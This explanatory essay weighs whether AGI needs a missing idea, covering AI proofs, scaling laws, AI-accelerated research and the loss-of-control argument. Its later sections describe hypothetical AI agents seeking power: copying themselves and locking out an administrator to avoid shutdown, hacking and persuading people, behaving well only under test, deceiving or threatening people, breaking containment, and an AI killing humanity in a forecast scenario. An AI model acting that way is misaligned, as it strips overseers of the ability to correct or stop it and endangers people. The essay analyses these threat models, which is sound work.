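People posed all three problems. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Khot's conjecture connected so many other questions that it was influential for two decades before anyone proved it. Thinking of a conjecture like that is a different achievement from proving it. The AI systems must have posed many smaller questions, such as how long a chain of theta lifts should be, but they did so to solve a problem they had been given. Moshkovitz imagines a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas, in which AI could help them check and carry out those ideas.

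Explaining a result is also different from proving it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for digesting proofs, which includes finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and argue that a proof must give people understanding, so these AI proofs do not count.

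Their definition may be a good way to decide what mathematicians should value. But it doesn't change what the systems can do, since the theorem is true whether or not anybody enjoys reading its proof. People can also understand some AI proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), human experts have already unpacked the October result about the zeros.

### Where nobody can check the answer

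Mathematics has unusually good checks. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, dozens of people ran the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they used two separate tools to confirm that it proved exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, then checked the steps with several independent programs, all in about a day. Mistakes are more likely to get through without such checks. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers the next day because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. Aaronson noted in November that none of the AI results with a computer-checked proof had needed to be retracted.

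Nobody can check a theory of history or a plan for a new school in this way. Training on checkable answers may have made the models inventive mainly in fields where answers can be checked. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the missing ingredient would be good judgment about ideas that no program can check, rather than the ability to come up with them.

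### A test from 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that would address some of these doubts. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of the material was available by then. Einstein had already published special relativity and argued that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces for other reasons. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Nobody had yet combined these into the idea that matter curves space and time. The system would have to see that gravity needed a new theory and recognize a good one, with little evidence besides Mercury's orbit to check it against.

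A success would be very hard to dismiss as recombination without dismissing Einstein's work too. But a failure would be difficult to interpret. There is far less text from before 1911 than LLM developers normally use, so the system might fail for lack of data. The researchers would also have to keep every later edition, footnote and encyclopedia entry that hinted at the answer out of the training data, and avoid hinting at it in their own questions.

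Almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity. A machine that matched most of them would satisfy many definitions of AGI, so the test sets a higher standard than the missing-ingredient argument requires. It is a good way to find out whether AI can do what Einstein did, but a system could fail it and still do nearly any office job.

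## Whether scaling is enough, and how long a missing idea would take

The candidates so far have all been abilities or mechanisms. Some researchers think that current systems mostly need more of what they already have, and that scaling, which means using more computation, more data and larger networks, would turn them into AGI. If scaling is enough, step 2 of the argument is false, and how long AGI takes depends on money, chips and electricity rather than on a discovery.

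### The case for size

Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for relying on computation in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then simpler methods overtook those programs by using far more computation to search and learn.

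Transformer describes an older kind of program, built in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections. Its developers asked doctors how they recognized an infection and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program left out anything the doctors knew but couldn't put into words.

Sutton's essay advised choosing methods that keep improving as computers get faster. People often cite it in favor of bigger LLMs, but Sutton thinks LLMs depend too much on human writing. Someone can accept his advice and still doubt that LLMs are the right method to scale.

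Alexander's comparison of rats and people is a biological version of the argument. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, 430 times as many as a rat's 200 million, in a broadly similar arrangement. Our ancestors' brains also roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which left little time for new mechanisms to evolve. But an African elephant has about 257 billion nerve cells, three times as many as a person. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as ours. Size seems to help most in the right structure, and a sceptic could say that AI lacks that structure.

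### What the scaling formula predicts

AI researchers can measure the effect of size directly. In 2022, a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text, then fitted a formula to the results. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited network and limited text. The team also trained a model called Chinchilla, and the table compares the formula's prediction for Chinchilla with its prediction for a model with ten times as many weights and tokens.

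| | Chinchilla | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Penalty for limited network | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The larger model needs about a hundred times as much computation, because ten times as many tokens pass through a network ten times the size. Researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed the data in 2024 and put the first number in the formula at about 1.82 instead of 1.69. In their version, no model could get the loss down to 1.81, however large. Both versions predict steady improvement, with each equal reduction in loss taking more computation than the last.

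It is hard to tell from the loss what a model will be able to do. A loss of 1.94 is what a model would have if it gave every correct token a probability of about 14 percent, and a loss of 1.81 corresponds to about 16 percent. A small drop like this can include a large gain in one ability, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that 100 tokens in a million are the answers to hard sums. If a model raises the probability it gives those answers from 1 percent to 99 percent, it has learned arithmetic, yet its average loss falls by only about 0.0005. The formula could therefore predict the loss perfectly without showing which abilities a larger model would gain.

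### New things to scale

The 2022 formula covers only learning from text, and developers have since found other uses for extra computation. One is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which Transformer credits with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and using computers. Another is letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts when it is used. If a model solves a problem on 10 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. This is very useful when a program can pick out the correct answer, but much less so when nobody can identify it.

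These changes make it harder to separate scaling from new ideas. Astral Codex Ten lists chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and chain of thought (2024) as landmark discoveries, along with the transformer. Someone who said in 2021 that bigger text predictors would not be enough may have been right, but the extra ideas were fairly small, and developers could scale those too.

Scaling also has to remain affordable. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that continuing to scale until 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars and gigawatts of power. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

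### Two measures of breadth

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's researchers assume that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty d, and that the model's score is roughly

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − d)))

where k is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They then look for the values that best fit all the known scores, which lets them compare models that took different tests. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a k of 0.1, a model at 169 would score 60 percent and a model at 174 would score 71 percent.

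In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress at that rate.

The Remote Labor Index, which is closer to ordinary work, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. An agent succeeds on a project if human judges consider its work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent in November 2026, about twice as many as its nearest rivals in Anthropic's results.

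Concluding from the 2.5 percent that LLMs lacked something essential for real work would have been a bad mistake, as the rise over the next 13 months showed. But companies keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from scale and how much from new ideas. More training might fix the failures in the remaining 58.7 percent, or many of them could have a common cause that it won't fix.

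The Epoch index is less suited to finding such a cause, because a model can lose points only for weaknesses that at least one benchmark measures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### What researchers expect

Ilya Sutskever, whose work in 2012 helped show the power of scaling, now thinks the field needs new ideas. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and, as Transformer reports, says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." Demis Hassabis is less sure. He says existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50 percent. Continual learning and world models are obvious candidates.

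In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three AI researchers which technical obstacle would most likely be the reason if superintelligence did not exist in 2036 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that models might keep mastering every benchmark without their skills carrying over to the real world, and that continual learning might prove extremely hard. He considered this unlikely, because skills learned through reinforcement learning already carry over to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said that each new model seems like AGI until people have used it for about a month. He found it hard to predict how many more times this would happen.

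In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the survey that sceptics cite most often. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. That is strong evidence of what many researchers believed at the time. But the respondents answered before most of the progress described above, and they may have disagreed about what counted as a current approach. Someone could also answer "very unlikely" and still expect researchers to find the missing idea within five years.

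Believing that AGI needs a new idea implies little about how long that idea will take to find. *A Bear Case*, a forum post from early 2025, predicts that no known way of improving AI will be enough for AGI, yet its author says, "I don't know the timings".

### How long is the wait for an idea?

In his 2026 reply to the sceptics in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI, and asks how big the missing idea would have to be. The human brain is a network of neurons, so he expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. The missing idea would then be about as important as the transformer, which was nine years old in 2026, or at most as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

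He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. One version assumes that the present is equally likely to be any point in the interval between two big ideas. If the last one came T years ago, the chance that the next comes within t years is then

t / (T + t)

| Size of idea needed | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 9 years | Within 16 years | Within 30 years |
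|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the transformer (T = 9) | 25% | 36% | 50% | 64% | 77% |
| Like deep learning (T = 16) | 16% | 24% | 36% | 50% | 65% |

Alexander emphasizes the early part of this range, a 25 percent chance within three to five years. That is enough to undermine step 4, because nobody should call something far off if it has a one in four chance of being close. But the same formula gives a 23 percent chance that another advance like the transformer would take more than 30 years, and a 35 percent chance for another advance like deep learning.

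Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than Lindy's law suggests, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems are starting to help them. He also expects a new idea to take effect quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large computers now exist. He thinks that if LLMs stopped improving, the leading companies would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already had, then continue where they left off.

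The biggest weakness in this argument is that the next important idea may not be the one AGI needs. A discovery as important as the transformer could make AI much cheaper without helping it to keep learning. AGI might also need several discoveries. Alexander's own list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Slow computers explain part of that gap, but the estimate still depends heavily on which interval someone chooses.

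A new method might also need data that today's companies don't have. Oliver Cameron, who runs a world-model company, told Transformer that current world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The video needed to improve them is still scarce, so already having the computers would not remove all of the delay.

Several readers raised further doubts in the comments on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post. One pointed out that companies racing to build AGI are presumably pursuing every promising approach already. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, to study new designs, which is some evidence for this. If the companies are already searching hard, they may not have much more effort to put into new ideas when scaling stalls. Another reader argued that an early version of a new idea might be useless in practice. An assistant that learned on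 the job but needed a hundred times as much teaching as a person would have to see a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten. A third wanted people who predict AGI soon to explain why they will not repeat the mistakes behind so many failed technology forecasts. That is a fair request, but past failures are equally a reason to distrust a confident forecast that AGI is decades away.

The table gives the chance that researchers find all the necessary ideas in time, based on a toy model with invented numbers. The model assumes that ideas arrive at random, once every three years on average.

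| Ideas needed | Within 3 years | Within 3 years, research twice as fast | Within 10 years | Within 10 years, research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| Two | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Five | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

Suppose two ideas are missing and the expected number of discoveries in three years is 1. The chance of at least two discoveries in that time is then 1 − 2/e, or 0.26. If research runs twice as fast, the expected number is 2 and the chance rises to 0.59. Nobody knows the true rate or how many ideas are missing, so the model cannot predict when AGI will arrive. But it shows that AGI could arrive within three years even if two ideas are missing, and that a moderate increase in the speed of research could make this much more likely.

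### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 trying to measure such an increase. It interviewed staff and examined internal records of test results, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) summarizes the results. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

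The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

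Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, considers it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling overall progress would require far more than doubling researchers' work. Suppose that better methods and extra training computation each contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total while computation still contributes one unit, better methods must contribute three. Finding them takes both researchers'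 work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, output grows with the square root of work, so tripling output requires nine times the work.

Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements are made first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. That similar figure adds less support than it seems to, because METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and METR's previous research found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

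Cotra points out that simply extrapolating this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes a similar view and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.) But the trend is only about a year old, and bottlenecks may appear later. Schulman told Patel that a researcher doesn't become 100 times as productive by using a model that writes vastly more code than a person. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, making it instant can only double the researcher's output.

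By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt reported that about 88 percent of code changes at the company still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Yet in late November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

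The two statements from Google can be reconciled. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be doing much of the work needed just to maintain the old pace. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term more loosely in an interview than the company did in a safety report. The difference from Anthropic could be real, since the two companies may use AI in different ways, or it could come from how each measured progress.

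Even METR's figure of two is not equivalent to the toy model's "twice as fast", because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which a company can speed up by refining methods it already has. Nobody has published a comparable measure of how much AI speeds up the discovery of basic new methods. AI might be good at discovering them, because people can test a learning algorithm, just as they can check a proof. They can train a model with the algorithm and see how well the model learns. But a method that works in a small network may fail in a large one, and each large test takes time and a lot of computing power.

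## Whether the argument for catastrophe requires AGI

Even if the missing idea takes decades to find, weaker AI systems might cause a catastrophe first. Step 5 of the argument, the claim that only AGI could cause one, rules this out. Whether that claim is true depends on how the catastrophe would happen and which abilities an AI system would need to cause it.

### Present harm and future harm

*The AI we should fear is already here* (Acemoglu, 2021) started that year's dispute on Alexander's blog, but it says almost nothing about how a catastrophe could happen. Acemoglu wrote that AI had concentrated on narrow tasks and had nothing "close to true reasoning", then listed the harm it was already doing: China was using it to watch the Uyghurs, American courts were using it in bail and sentencing decisions, and it was distorting public debate on social media.

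Acemoglu thought AI's effects on work might be the worst of its harms. In his research with three colleagues, firms that increased their use of AI by 1 percent cut their hiring by about 1 percent. He thought AI was good enough to replace workers but not good enough to raise productivity so much that it created jobs elsewhere, as a spectacular technology might. He concluded that people should deal with these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence."

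Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that the conclusion does not follow. Climate change already contributes to wildfires, but nobody takes this as proof that it cannot cause famines by 2100. He also looked up a paper on hiring, which found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for other kinds of job but detected no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

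Alexander agreed that the surveillance was real and terrible, but argued that any powerful general technology makes evildoers more efficient, as electricity does for police states that use it for cameras and fences. He argued that superintelligence would be different because it would be "an entirely new class of actor", with ethics that people only partly control.

Acemoglu gave no reason to think that superintelligence is impossible, distant or safe, so he had no basis for telling people to stop worrying about it. His article makes more sense as advice about limited attention. If legislators will pass only one law on AI, perhaps it should be about hiring or surveillance. But that also depends on how likely the larger danger is, which he did not discuss. Alexander showed that the article fails to refute the danger, but he did not show that the danger is real. He mentioned that experts such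 as the AI researcher Stuart Russell were worried, which is only a reason to look into the question. Both men were writing about superintelligence, so neither considered whether a less general system could also be a new kind of actor.

Acemoglu has since become more impressed by AI. *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he praises AI's mathematical proofs and thinks anyone who still calls it a stochastic parrot has their "head in the sand". He still worries most about work, and doubts that liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70 percent of people became jobless. But AI that could replace so many people would be close to AGI by Alexander's definition, so this fear partly depends on the kind of progress that Acemoglu told readers not to dwell on in 2021.

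Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a case similar to Acemoglu's original one. He says that AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse. He could be right about the effect of such talk whether or not the danger is real, so his argument is little evidence for or against the danger.

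### What the loss-of-control argument needs

The usual argument for catastrophe is about losing control. AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people become unable to stop or correct them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a detailed version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
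- **Agentic planning:** it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He gives six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

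| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build APS systems at a cost they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways and cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
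| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5 percent and called it "highly-unstable". By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

None of the six premises mentions AGI. An APS system has to be better than people at some set of tasks, but that set could be small. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the same premises and adds the precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. A system would need this knowledge to behave well in tests and differently afterwards, but the knowledge doesn't require human-like breadth either.

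A missing ingredient matters most for premise 1, because it could prevent developers from building APS systems at all. Carlsmith's probabilities for the other five premises multiply to 7.9 percent. Someone who accepts those but thinks APS systems are only half as likely as Carlsmith does would put the risk at 2.6 percent. To get the risk below one in a thousand, they would have to be almost 99 percent sure that nobody will be able to build an APS system by 2070. That much confidence about 44 years of research would be hard to justify, because people know so little about how long it takes to find a missing idea.

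Doubts about other premises matter just as much. If premises 3 and 5 each had a probability of 20 percent, the overall probability would be 1.3 percent, and if each had 80 percent, it would be 21 percent. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the Harvard psychologist's objection to this kind of reasoning, in which people build a long chain of abstract steps, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Multiplying the probabilities partly meets the objection, since each new assumption lowers the total, but it does not correct a badly guessed probability. The objection applies equally to the six doubtful steps from "something is missing" to "there is no need to worry".

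### Three systems compared

Three examples help separate general intelligence from the properties that Carlsmith's argument depends on. The first is a superhuman Go program like AlphaZero. The second is an imaginary planner that is brilliant at hacking and persuasion but poor at nearly everything else. The third is an assistant that can do almost any intellectual task but has no goals that outlast the conversation.

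| | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | No | Only on the board | No | No |
| Hacker and persuader | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistant without lasting goals | Yes | Only within a task | Yes | By many definitions |

The Go program looks many moves ahead, but winning at Go brings little power, and the program models only the board. It doesn't represent the possibility that someone will unplug the computer in the middle of a game. More training would make it better at Go without changing this.

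The AI that hacks and persuades could steal passwords, talk employees into approving payments, and rent computers to run copies of itself. It would still score low on mathematics or visual processing under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. But it has all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the loss-of-control argument applies to it even though it is not an AGI.

In practice, a system this good at hacking and persuasion would probably be fairly good at many other things, so it is reasonable to doubt that anyone could build such a lopsided one. Persuading people takes language and knowledge of how they live, and a plan that lasts for weeks will run into many kinds of surprises. But the system could still lack several of the abilities that people say AGI needs. Breaking into computers takes no physical skill and often no new ideas, since old tricks such as a fake email from the boss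 still work. A model of consequences is essential, because strategic awareness depends on one. Continual learning would help with long plans, since a planner that fell into the same trap again and again, as KataGo does, would be easier to stop.

Premise 5 is harder for the narrow planner to satisfy. Hacking and persuasion alone might cause enormous damage, but permanently taking power from nearly everyone would also involve armies, factories and power stations. Carlsmith's premise is that power-seeking produces this result in aggregate, so many systems with different skills could bring it about together. The catastrophe may therefore require a wide range of abilities without requiring any one system to have them all.

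The assistant has the opposite profile. It might meet every criterion for general intelligence, but once it has answered a question or drafted a contract, it has no further goal. Someone could still misuse it. Its owner could also run it in a loop and tell it to increase a company's sales over the next year, which would give it an objective to plan for. Whether it has lasting goals therefore depends on how people use it as well as on how developers built it.

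### General capability as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people could have all the benefits of AGI without building a single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a world of AI services, each with a limited task, a budget and a deadline. Someone who wants a house might get drawings from one service, a structural check from another and a cost estimate from a third, then choose a design. If no suitable service exists, other services develop one. Together they can do whatever people ask, so the collection is general even though each service is specialized. AI research could also become a set of services and speed up a great deal without any individual system rewriting itself.

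Carlsmith argues that a system can be dangerous without being general. Drexler argues that a collection of separate services could provide general capability without the danger Carlsmith describes, because nothing in the collection would have goals of its own that power would serve. If developers built AI this way, premise 2 would fail, because they would have little reason to build planning agents when separate services could do the same work.

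But somebody has to choose the services, pass results between them and notice when something has gone wrong. A company that leaves this work to an agent can move faster than one that pays people to do it. An agent that decides which services to call, in what order and for what purpose is starting to plan. Drexler accepted that people could build agents, and hoped that a world that already had many advanced services could defend itself against them.

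An LLM that translates a letter and then stops is very close to what Drexler had in mind, but developers also sell the same models as agents that work for hours on their own. His alternative looks technically feasible, but customers still seem to want agents.

### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker is sceptical about several of the premises. In September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in a Quillette article, saying that such debates are a spectator sport. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the one where an AI built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. Alexander answered in October, and Pinker replied at much greater length in November.

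One of their disagreements is about motivation. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduces an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Pinker has long thought that it does not. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes him mocking the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". People have such drives because their ancestors competed with one another, and a machine has no ancestors like that. The 2021 discussion's example of a capybara that became a genius and kept sitting in the water illustrates much the same point.

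The standard reply, called instrumental convergence, is that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a planner may seek them without caring about them for their own sake. If a company tells an agent to keep its website running, the agent's plan might include copying itself onto other computers and locking out the administrator who might switch it off, because both would help keep the site up.

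This answers the point about lust well, but it shows only that seeking power would be useful to the agent, not that the agent will seek it. Developers might train the agent to give more weight to what the company would object to, and then it would leave the administrator alone. It is still unclear how hard such training is, and Carlsmith gave only a 40 percent chance to his premise that it is much harder than building an agent that merely looks safe.

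Pinker also thinks the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs no more philosophical notion of intelligence than that. He argues that a later model will at some point be more intelligent than people, because nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just short of that.

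Alexander and Pinker had tested their views against each other before. In 2022, Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not calculate how many trophies would be on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could do the sum.

Alexander also cites research that finds a general factor of intelligence in people, rats and primates, meaning that individuals or species that do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in these tasks. The pattern in AI is weaker evidence of a general factor than it seems, because each generation of models has more data and computation than the last,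 which could improve many separate abilities at once.

The record of predictions favors Alexander. But Pinker is right that a machine cannot learn what is in a locked filing cabinet or how a new virus will spread by thinking alone. That limits how fast an AI could act on a plan, but it gives less protection against an agent that can search records, ask people questions and run experiments. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, mentions the related argument that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. This seems more plausible for winning an election, where much depends on luck and other people, than for finding faults in software.

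This disagreement matters for step 5 because Pinker's view of intelligence weakens the claim that only AGI could be dangerous, even though he uses it against the doom scenarios. If abilities rise together, as Alexander believes, a system good enough to take power will probably be good at almost everything, so in practice the danger would come with something close to AGI. But if abilities are as separate as Pinker believes, a machine could become superhuman at persuasion while still being worse than a child at other things. People who were waiting for general intelligence before they worried would then get no warning.

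*Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker's November reply (2026), begins with one of those scenarios, taken from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander helped write in 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI wins people's trust, cures most diseases and ends poverty. It spreads factories and solar panels across the prairies and ice caps, then kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons because people are in the way.

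Pinker objects to such stories partly because AI runs on chips that people make and electricity that people generate. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary of the exchange, Robbins (2026) reports Alexander's answer that people will hand over control. The scenario works the same way, since the AI has its own factories before it attacks. People might give up control through a series of reasonable decisions, such as letting an AI run a chip factory because it makes fewer mistakes than the managers. Still, this would take time, and each decision would give people a chance to stop.

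If robots are missing an essential ingredient of physical skill, as LeCun suspects, an AI would need people to build and repair its machines, so killing everyone would also end the AI. But it could still take power, because it could pay, deceive or threaten people into doing that work.

Pinker and Alexander also disagree about numbers. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at one in five at one time and one in three at another. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". He has a point, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and an estimate that changes this much is clearly rough. But calling a scenario preposterous also implies a probability, a very low one, so Pinker needs evidence for his judgment too. Robbins adds that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it.

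### A normal technology, or a social one

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have more time and more control than Alexander expects, though they don't call the danger preposterous. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that the important question is how much power a technology gives to change one's environment, rather than how intelligent it is. AI gains that power only when people use it, and they adopt it slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. AlphaZero mastered its games in hours, but driverless cars took more than two decades because their developers could not let them crash millions of times.

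Narayanan and Kapoor also collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", quotes these arguments and answers them. It argues that the boldest users set the pace, not the most careful ones. Hospitals may hesitate to buy an AI system, but in one study, 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The group thinks the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model immediately. Teenagers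 learn to drive in months, so twenty years cannot be a natural limit on how fast anything could learn to do it.

The figure for doctors shows how quickly people will consult AI, but it is less relevant to losing control of it. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still decides whether to prescribe the drug. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be weaker if people were letting AI systems act without approval, as software developers already do with coding agents. Aaronson noted that some agents broke out of containment in 2026.

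The two sides disagree less about the role of intelligence than they appear to. Carlsmith also defines advanced capability by the power that a task brings, and his argument would work without the word "intelligence". They mainly disagree about premises 4 and 5, especially whether people could contain a capable system that had the wrong goals. The AI Futures Project says that Narayanan and Kapoor think control would be enough, without alignment. Control means limiting what a system can do, for example by monitoring it and restricting its access to other computers, while alignment means giving it goals that people would approve of.

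Narayanan and Kapoor's essay recommends resilience as the main aim of AI policy, meaning that society should be able to limit the damage when something goes wrong and recover from it. Resilience takes time to build and helps against many kinds of failure, so this recommendation does not support waiting for AGI before preparing.

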